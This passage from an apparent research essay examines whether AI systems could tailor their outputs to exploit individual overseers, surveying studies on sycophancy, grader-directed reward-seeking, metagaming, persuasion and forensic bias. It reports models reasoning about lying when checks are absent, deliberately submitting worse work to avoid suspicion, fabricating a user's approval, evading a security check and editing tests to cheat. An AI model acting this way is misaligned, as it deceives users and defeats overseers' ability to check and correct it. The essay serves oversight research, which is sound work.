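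The model's written reasoning was also misleading. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it sometimes misread the situation to do so. It had not been trained to write such reasoning. A monitor that relied on the stated motive would have approved many of these replies.

This is an early result on a small model. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same general pattern, so it is probably not specific to Llama, but they too are far behind current systems. The bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to find and target a weakness if one exists and the prompt contains a clue to it, but it doesn't measure how often real people reward bad answers.

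### What real people reward

Feedback from real users seems to have made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, the sycophancy came from training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on OpenAI's website, and the company had to withdraw an update because the flattery had become so bad. This looks like a case of a model exploiting a bias that many users share. The flattery was easy to notice because it was so widespread, and it might have been missed if the model had flattered only one user in fifty.

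More systematic evidence suggests that human feedback favours agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. They counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of this preference arose where the user was right and agreeing was correct.

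The three groups of raters differed most on some of the cases where agreeing with the user was wrong. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. HH-RLHF raters favoured it by 3.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends partly on who is judging and what the researchers ask them to judge. A model trained on pooled feedback would get a mixed signal, but a model that could tell the groups apart would get higher ratings by flattering the Chatbot Arena voters and correcting the others.

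In the same study, the researchers varied the judge and kept the model the same. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, against an automated judge whose scoring instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose these values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the versions whose judges emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those whose judges played them down. When the values were chosen at random, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others. Training does therefore shift a model towards a particular judge's preferences, although the shift in this experiment was modest.

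### What models do with a user profile

A model can adapt to one person without training on that person's verdicts. It may already have a general tendency to please, and it can use a stored profile to tailor its answers to that person. Two studies tested this by giving trained models information about a user and measuring how the models' answers changed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented people, designed to draw out agreement that the facts didn't justify. Adding a matching profile of the person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality belonged to someone else, while long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly. Some of the increase was therefore a response to social context in general rather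 than adaptation to the individual.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who made an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then gave several models either the conversations or a memory profile distilled from them, and asked the models for personal advice. Memory profiles raised excessive agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

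Their second test, on political explanations, bears more directly on tailoring. Participants rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the model could infer those views accurately, and the shift was roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71 per cent of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 those of 45 per cent. When these models could infer someone's views, they seem to have mirrored them to some extent without any instruction to please.

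Both studies measured agreement or mirroring rather than whether an overseer approved work she should have rejected. Some mirroring is harmless or useful. Still, the studies make it harder to argue that a model won't use what it knows about its user.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its grader and a model that serves its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to tell them apart. They taught two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behavior.

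The researchers taught the beliefs through fictional documents. One copy of the model trained on thousands of memos, news articles and textbook passages describing a world in which OpenAI's automated grader prefers, for example, single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each authority liked, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate.

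Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. The researchers also had a reason for including a second authority. In trial runs, models that learned one authority's preference often inferred that other authorities shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style in the belief that users wanted it too. With the authorities in open conflict, the model has to side with one of them. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

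gap = $R$(grader wants $f$, rival wants the opposite) − $R$(grader wants the opposite, rival wants $f$)

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, which keeps rates near 0 or 100 per cent comparable with those in the middle.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to serve the grader, one to serve users and one to serve OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to serve every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two of the versions, but the one trained to serve users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

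The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of the training that gave OpenAI's o3 its capabilities, none of which had received safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three matters of coding style, both directions of belief, and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European law). Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

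That comparison helps to answer the worry that later checkpoints may simply have been better at absorbing the documents. If so, the gaps between users, leadership and European law should have grown as well. However, the growth was clear only on short programming tasks and a task about promises, and was weaker and less certain on two others.

The researchers repeated the experiment with honesty, because quotation marks have no moral importance. In one world the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leadership demanded honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. The model was given a coding task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column, calculated from those rates, compares the odds of breaking it under the two beliefs.

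| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 70 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, so reading that the grader rewarded completion changed little, while reading that it rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

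Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one matter of style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have developed a broader tendency to satisfy its grader.

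The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Teaching a model new beliefs may also change it in ways the researchers did not intend. Within those limits, the experiment isolates the disposition that the third premise requires, because both copies were the same model before training on the documents and afterwards differed mainly in what they had learned about the judge. The same design could test tailoring directly. For example, researchers could teach one copy that a named reviewer never looks closely at how programs handle dates, teach the other that she always does, and then count the date errors in the work each copy sends her.

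### Reasoning about graders in current models

Safety training normally follows the stage that Højmark and colleagues studied, so their checkpoints are a poor guide to what users of the finished o3 saw. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed the same training run through to the released model. They define metagaming as reasoning about grading or monitoring that isn't part of the task's own scenario. Such reasoning became more common during capabilities training, including in tasks where the model's reasoning didn't get longer, and more recent training runs have shown the same trend.

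Some of this reasoning was about what the judge could see. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted earlier in private. It reasoned, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", then considered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets. Reasoning about what a judge can't check is close to what tailoring requires, although here the supposed gap came from the rules of the situation, not from anyone's habits.

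Later training had mixed effects on metagaming. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the late checkpoint and the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In an impossible programming task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately, it more than doubled. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large fall occurred because the model's motives improved or because it stopped writing down such reasoning. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses.

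The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* goes through the published transcript examples and questions whether they support the OpenAI researchers' reading. This criticism applies less to Højmark and colleagues' experiment because it measures what models do. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* found lower scores for the released o3 than for the checkpoints, and a discussion of it suggests that safety training reduced the tendency. The discussion also quotes the OpenAI researchers as saying that such reasoning increased again when they gave already safety-trained models more capabilities training, though they had not studied this in depth.

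Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos 5 describes looking for the same thing inside the model, using a tool that turns its internal activity into written descriptions. These descriptions can include fabricated details, so the company checked the results with probes. In some coding environments used for training, the model often represented internally that it was being graded without mentioning it. Usually this seemed to be passive awareness, but sometimes the model appeared to be choosing its actions to satisfy the grader. Both became more common as training went on.

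Anthropic then suppressed this awareness. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or say that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, although the substance of its solutions stayed largely the same. These results suggest that the model had been presenting its work in ways that raised its score without improving the work, which would be tailoring if the grader were a particular person.

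The company does not consider the findings alarming. The effects were mostly superficial, awareness of grading was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic, and the tested version of the model differed from the released one in important ways. But the low rate in real use is only partly relevant to human oversight, because a person who reviews every piece of work is also a judge, and a system may come to treat her as one.

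Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) counted only cases in which the model mentioned a grader that its prompt had not mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, this happened in most of the longer agentic coding episodes, where the model works through a programming task step by step, and the rate did not rise much afterwards. In environments designed to train good conduct, the rate was around 5 per cent at the end of training. Anthropic thinks that most of these cases did not involve exploiting the grader.

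In a few cases, models have gone beyond thinking about a grader and shaped their work for it. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that had obtained the correct answers without permission. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This required some idea of what reviewers in general would find suspicious, but not of what any particular reviewer would.

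### From graders to named overseers

None of these experiments used a real, identified person as the judge. The users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were simulated, with weaknesses that the researchers had chosen. The graders in the o3 and Claude training runs were mostly programs or other models. An automated grader also gives huge numbers of verdicts by the same rule, which makes it easier to exploit than a human overseer. A model can learn to exploit that rule without learning to tell judges apart.

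Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. This is a serious objection to the third premise for the classic method of training, where anonymity protects the annotators. They make an exception for training in which annotators hold the conversations themselves, since what the annotators write may reveal who they are. The same is true of a commercial assistant whose users write the prompts, press the feedback buttons and have a stored profile.

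Anonymity during training does less to protect an overseer who works with the finished system every day. If training on many graders has produced a general tendency to look for what a judge will accept, the system can apply it to her using memory or the record of her past decisions, even if it never trained on her verdicts. There is some evidence for each part of this process. The o3 checkpoints acted on beliefs about a grader that they had acquired from documents, and several models became more agreeable when they received a user's profile. None of these studies gave a model a record of what one reviewer had missed and checked whether the model used it.

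No study or system card described here reports a deployed model tailoring its work to an identified overseer. The closest incidents in the September system card involve models getting round checks on their actions. In one, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete a job and free up computing power, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, it rewrote a routine command so that a malfunctioning security check wouldn't recognise it. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. They exploited weaknesses in a procedure and would have worked equally well with any user.

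No case of tailoring has been documented, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since the usual checks would probably miss it. Tailoring would hardly change average approval, and standard tests would lack the cues that identify the overseer. To detect it, a developer would have to give the same model the same tasks for different overseers, then check whether the overseer each wrong answer was written for is more likely to accept it than the others are.

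## Whether tailoring changes a person's judgement

The fourth premise is that a system that knows an overseer's weaknesses and is inclined to play to them would succeed in changing her verdict. Most of the relevant evidence comes from trials in which an AI system argues for a political opinion or asks for a donation, with or without information about the reader. On average, that information seems to make the system only slightly more persuasive. Other experiments, in which people judge whether an answer is correct, show that an AI system's wrong answers are often convincing without any tailoring.

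### The effect of knowing the reader

An AI system may persuade people because it argues well in general or because it adapts its arguments to each person. To isolate the effect of adapting, a trial has to compare the same system with and without information about the reader. Comparing AI with human writers measures general persuasiveness instead. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI with people, with 17,422 participants in total. It found almost no average difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations), although results varied widely between studies. The model had information about its readers in only one of the 12 comparisons.

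*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes that exception, a trial in which 900 Americans each had a short online debate with either GPT-4 or another participant. The topics included school uniforms, and the researchers assigned sides at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

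With the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 per cent, compared with a human opponent who had no information about the person they were debating. If someone facing that human opponent has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a given level of agreement, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2 per cent makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a chance of about 64 per cent (1.812 divided by 2.812). The table applies the same conversion to each type of opponent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

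| Opponent | Change in odds | Equivalent for a 50% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Human without personal information | (comparison group) | 50% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% (−42.2 to +23.0) | 46% (37 to 55) |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% (−16.2 to +77.3) | 55% (46 to 64) |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% (+26.0 to +160.7) | 64% (56 to 72) |

The 81.2 per cent therefore combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal information. On the 50 per cent baseline, the replacement accounts for about 5 of the 14 percentage points and the information for the other 9. Both estimates are uncertain, and the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human debaters showed no detectable gain from the same information, though they had only a few minutes to use it.

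GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without personal information. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the information changed which issues the model raised. If tailoring works that way, a check for unusual wording won't detect it.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four earlier studies (from 2024, with 1,788 participants in total) in which ChatGPT's personalised messages also influenced people more than its generic ones.

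### A much larger trial

The best estimate of tailoring's effect comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it. The second was to train the model on earlier conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts about each person. In the third, a reward model with the same information picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. No method added more than one percentage point to the change in opinion. On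 average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is very little compared with the roughly 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved opinions.

Prompting the model to focus on facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that just told it to be as persuasive as possible. That difference is about five times the gain from personalisation. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points, so the gain from personalisation was equivalent to that of about one and a half extra claims.

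The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In one of the experiments, asking for facts and evidence reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for one version of GPT-4o and from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5. But when the researchers told another model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than whether they were false. An overseer with limited time has a similar problem, since a system can always give her more claims than she can check. Most people share this weakness, so a system can exploit it without knowing who she is.

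The larger trial deserves more weight than Salvi and colleagues' result, though that result may still be right. The larger trial had about 85 times as many participants, and the smaller one's confidence intervals are consistent with a much weaker effect. The format may also explain part of the difference. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of point mattered. A model that makes 25 claims in one conversation will probably include the point that matters to a particular person even without tailoring. If this explanation is right, overseers who read only a short summary of a system's work are more vulnerable to tailoring than those who read a long report.

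### Messages written for someone else

If a message works because it suits one person, it should work less well on someone very different. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this, with 658 and 642 American participants. Each participant saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, and others addressed a type of reader defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants saw posts for their own type and for the opposite type. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would also see posts written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

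Correct personalisation increased donations only in the second experiment, where participants gave an average of 13.7 per cent of their bonus to each personalised post and 11.1 per cent to each generic one. The first experiment showed no significant difference.

Misdirected posts, which were written for the wrong reader, did worse than generic ones on some measures. They attracted smaller donations in the first experiment, but in the second, donations were almost identical, at 11.0 per cent for misdirected posts and 11.1 per cent for generic ones. In both experiments, participants liked GPT-4.5's misdirected posts less than its generic ones and found them less persuasive. In the second, they rated the misdirected posts 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness on average, against 4.94 for the generic posts and 4.93 for the correctly personalised ones. Misdirected posts by human writers did not do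 significantly worse than generic ones, perhaps because people adapted their writing less.

The penalty matters for assigning overseers at random, since a system that tailors its work to one person might lose approval when someone else judges it. However, Caffier and colleagues compared readers of opposite types, and two engineers on the same team are usually much more alike. The stake, a share of ten cents, was also very small.

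### Adapting to a reader's pulse and pupils

A model can also pick up information about someone during a conversation. In a small experiment reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received summaries of the measurements. Participants did not learn that this was possible until after the second conversation.

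In the first two conversations, participants rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over the whole experiment, participants moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with measurements and 12 of 46 without. Once participants knew about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but these conversations always came last, so other changes during the session may have contributed.

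These effects are large, but they may not come from anything the model learned about the person. Whenever the model received a participant's measurements, it was also told to infer their state, choose a tone and adapt to them. It then asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might have worked better on anyone. A fairer test would keep the instructions the same but give the model another participant's measurements. If the model was more persuasive with the participant's own measurements, the personal information would explain the difference.

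### Why political persuasion is an imperfect guide

The persuasion trials can't show whether personalisation makes people worse at judging what is correct, because someone who changes their mind about taxation or gives to charity hasn't necessarily made a mistake. An argument that helps a reader understand an issue can move her rating as much as one that exploits a blind spot. For oversight, tailoring can be said to have made judgement worse only if reviewers approve more wrong work.

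It is unclear whether overseers are easier or harder to influence than participants in these trials. Many overseers are experts who can run tests and whose job is to look for mistakes. But an overseer usually has no opinion about whether a new program works before she sees it, while people may have held their political views for years. Salvi and colleagues could not confirm that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human on the topics where opinions were strongest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. This fading matters less for an overseer, because the effect needs to last only until she approves the output.

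Approval is also a yes-or-no decision, so a small change in an overseer's confidence matters only when she is close to the threshold. Suppose she approves any answer she thinks is at least 80 per cent likely to be correct. If her confidence in wrong answers is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, raising it by 0.43 points means she would approve 43 more of every 10,000 wrong answers. If it is spread evenly from 75 to 85 per cent, the same change means she would approve 430 more. The second case is more likely when a system keeps revising its work until it almost passes.

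The biggest difference is that the systems in the political and donation trials mostly had data on people's demographics and opinions, which they used to choose arguments. A system with data on what an overseer fails to check might not need to persuade her of anything. For example, if a reviewer never checks how programs handle dates, the system can leave a date error in place without mentioning it. A small effect of personalised arguments is therefore weak evidence about how well this kind of concealment would work.

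### Judges with different beliefs

Experiments on questions with right and wrong answers come closer to oversight. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Judges gave an initial answer on each claim, then either followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or discussed the claim with a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions, and the table shows how often judges were right before and after each session.

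| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Single adviser: before | Single adviser: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, leaving them 15.2 points below mainstream judges who had seen a debate. For sceptical judges, the gap between the formats was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

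Those averages mix good advice with bad. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended up wrong 51 per cent of the time. Mainstream judges gave up the right answer in 61 per cent of their sessions and sceptical judges in 39 per cent. If the sessions were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. But each judge took part in several sessions, so the evidence is weaker than that, and Rahman and colleagues' test of whether the two formats affected the groups differently was not significant (p = 0.13).

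Judges had some ability to tell good advice from bad. When they started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, they changed their minds in 75 per cent of sessions. A persuasive adviser therefore did some good as well as harm, which a political persuasion trial would not have shown.

The adviser knew nothing about the human judges' backgrounds or beliefs, so the experiment did not test tailoring. It does suggest that a wrong adviser may mislead people with some beliefs more easily than people with others. A system that could identify the more vulnerable group could predict when a wrong answer was more likely to work. However, a belief that half the judges hold is a shared bias rather than an individual one.

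Rahman and colleagues tested a form of tailoring on simulated judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographics and beliefs of the human participants and had it judge debates in their place. These judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3 per cent when they did not. Knowing the profile gave the debater on the wrong side no obvious advantage, perhaps because its opponent could use the same information. This is only mildly reassuring about debate, since simulated people reproduce real people's mistakes poorly.

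### When checking makes a mistake more convincing

The adviser in that experiment was wrong far more often than most working AI systems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied the more realistic case in which people know that a system is usually right. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check.

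Participants who saw GPT-4's suggestions got 73 per cent of the questions right after twenty minutes of research on each, and those who didn't see them got 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone was right on 75 per cent, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every suggestion without checking it.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Experts thought that only 39 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert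 towards the right answer.

Participants showed some skepticism, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. They were also working outside their fields and had limited time. An experienced surgeon checking the surgical questions would probably have done better. But overseers of very capable systems will often be in a similar position to these participants, knowing less than the system and having good reason to expect it to be right.

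*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes an earlier experiment that tested a possible remedy. Each of 192 people answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This half was more accurate on questions that the model got wrong. Over all the questions, they were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone again scored 75 per cent.

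Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from a 2022 study in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This can produce good scores, but it leaves unchecked any answer the overseer can't judge herself. To get a wrong answer approved, a system would only need to detect that she couldn't judge it.

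### Individual and shared weaknesses

A rough comparison using Recchia and colleagues' data also suggests that whether someone got a question right depended much more on the question than on the person. In their statistical model of how much probability participants gave to the correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants, both in log-odds. The variance between questions was therefore almost nine times the variance between participants.

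The participants' overall scores also give little sign that some were generally better overseers than others. The standard deviation was 6 percentage points in the group with suggestions and 4 points in the group without them. If everyone had the same 74 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points over 48 questions.

Neither comparison rules out individual blind spots. One participant might have been careful about surgery and careless about contracts, and another the reverse, yet their overall scores would look the same. In the terms of the book *Noise*, the data show little level noise but can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. The freelancers may also have had unusually similar weaknesses because most knew little about the subjects. The fingerprint examiners who repeated 30 per cent of their false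 exclusions were trained experts, and their errors did have an individual component.

Shared weaknesses also limit how much a system can gain by exploiting individual ones. Suppose an overseer already approves half of all wrong answers because she trusts the system and can't check its claims. Tailoring can affect only the other half. If better oversight cut her approval of untailored wrong answers to 5 per cent, tailoring could have a much larger effect, and it would be more useful to a system whose other ways of winning approval no longer worked. The present evidence therefore supports concern about shared weaknesses first, but it doesn't show that individual weaknesses will remain unimportant as oversight improves.

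Researchers could test the fourth premise properly by adapting the three kinds of post in Caffier and colleagues' experiments. They would give overseers wrong answers in a generic version, a version tailored to them and a version tailored to a colleague, then compare how often the overseers approved each. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in approval from 30 to 40 per cent, the trial would need about 350 independent judgements of each version. Detecting a rise from 30 to 31 per cent would take about 33,000. No single overseer will judge that much work, so if the effect is as small as in the political trials, researchers could find it only by combining results from many overseers.

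## Blinding: what the overseer and the system are allowed to know

Blinding means withholding information either from the judge, because it could distort her judgement, or from the system she is judging, because it could reveal who she is. Forensic laboratories do the first when they keep confessions, criminal records and detectives' suspicions from the examiners who compare evidence. Preventing tailoring also requires withholding information about the judge from the system.

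### Experts who rarely learn whether they were right

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged and partial mark from a crime scene, with a clean print from a known person and decides by eye whether the same finger made both. Thompson (2023) notes in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* that examiners record no measurements and have no objective rule for how much similarity is enough. An overseer reading a long program is in much the same position, since she has no rule for how many doubts should stop her from approving it.

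Neither forensic examiners nor overseers get reliable feedback. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) quotes a forensic witness who put his error rate at zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". His testimony had presumably helped to secure those convictions, so they were poor evidence of his accuracy. An overseer makes a similar mistake by judging their own accuracy from the number of approved programs that nobody has complained about.

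The big difference is that a fingerprint stays the same whoever examines it, while an AI system can write a different output for each overseer, and training can reward the versions that overseers approve. Forensic error rates therefore measure how often experts misjudge material that nobody has tailored to them.

But the people who submit the evidence can adapt. A detective who has noticed that a certain examiner gives weight to confessions can mention one on the submission form. Thompson points out that examiners rely on police and prosecutors to tell them about the rest of the case, and that what they are told may be incomplete or slanted. Laboratories therefore have good reason to control what detectives tell examiners. An AI system that tailors its outputs to its overseer is more like the detective than the fingerprint.

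### Experts who contradict themselves

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent man, and several other experts confirmed the match. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a test that used this mistake. Five fingerprint experts had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the following year. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. It was actually a pair that the same expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The experts had instructions to ignore the story and judge only the prints. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one again called it a match.

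No comparison group saw the prints without the story, and examiners sometimes change their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) put the usual rate at about 10 per cent, citing the retest by Ulery and colleagues. In that retest, examiners failed to repeat 31 per cent of their identifications on comparisons they had rated difficult. Even at that rate, the chance of four or more experts out of five changing their minds would be only 3 or 4 per cent, so the story probably had an effect. However, the story was extreme and gave the experts a strong reason to look for differences.

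Two of the three researchers then ran a larger test with more ordinary information. This test is the source of a much-quoted figure, repeated in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), that examiners reversed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their past casework. Four pairs came with no background, and the other four came with a detail that contradicted the expert's earlier judgement, such as a confession for a pair the expert had excluded, or an alibi (the suspect was in police custody) for a pair the expert had matched.

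| Earlier judgement | Changed with no background | Changed with contradicting background |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Exclusion | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 2 of 24 (8%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |

The 17 per cent is therefore four judgements, against two in the comparison group. If the background had made no difference, four or more of the six changes would have fallen in the group with background about a third of the time by chance. All four changes in that group were away from a match, and no confession led an expert to declare a match that he or she had earlier ruled out. One of the six experts made three of the six changes, which is weak evidence, from a single person, that some people are easier to sway than others.

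Analysts have to interpret a mixture of several people's DNA, despite DNA evidence's reputation for objectivity. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian used data from a real gang rape case. One of the attackers had accepted a plea bargain and named other men, and his testimony was admissible only if other evidence supported it. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of these men from the mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the background to the case, to 17 other analysts who did casework at one accredited laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

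The plea bargain may have influenced the original analysts, but the result doesn't prove it. Analysts were not randomly assigned to learn about the plea bargain, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in training or guidelines. The disagreement among the 17 is firmer evidence. They worked in the same laboratory, followed the same guidelines and had no information about the case that could sway them, yet they reached three different conclusions.

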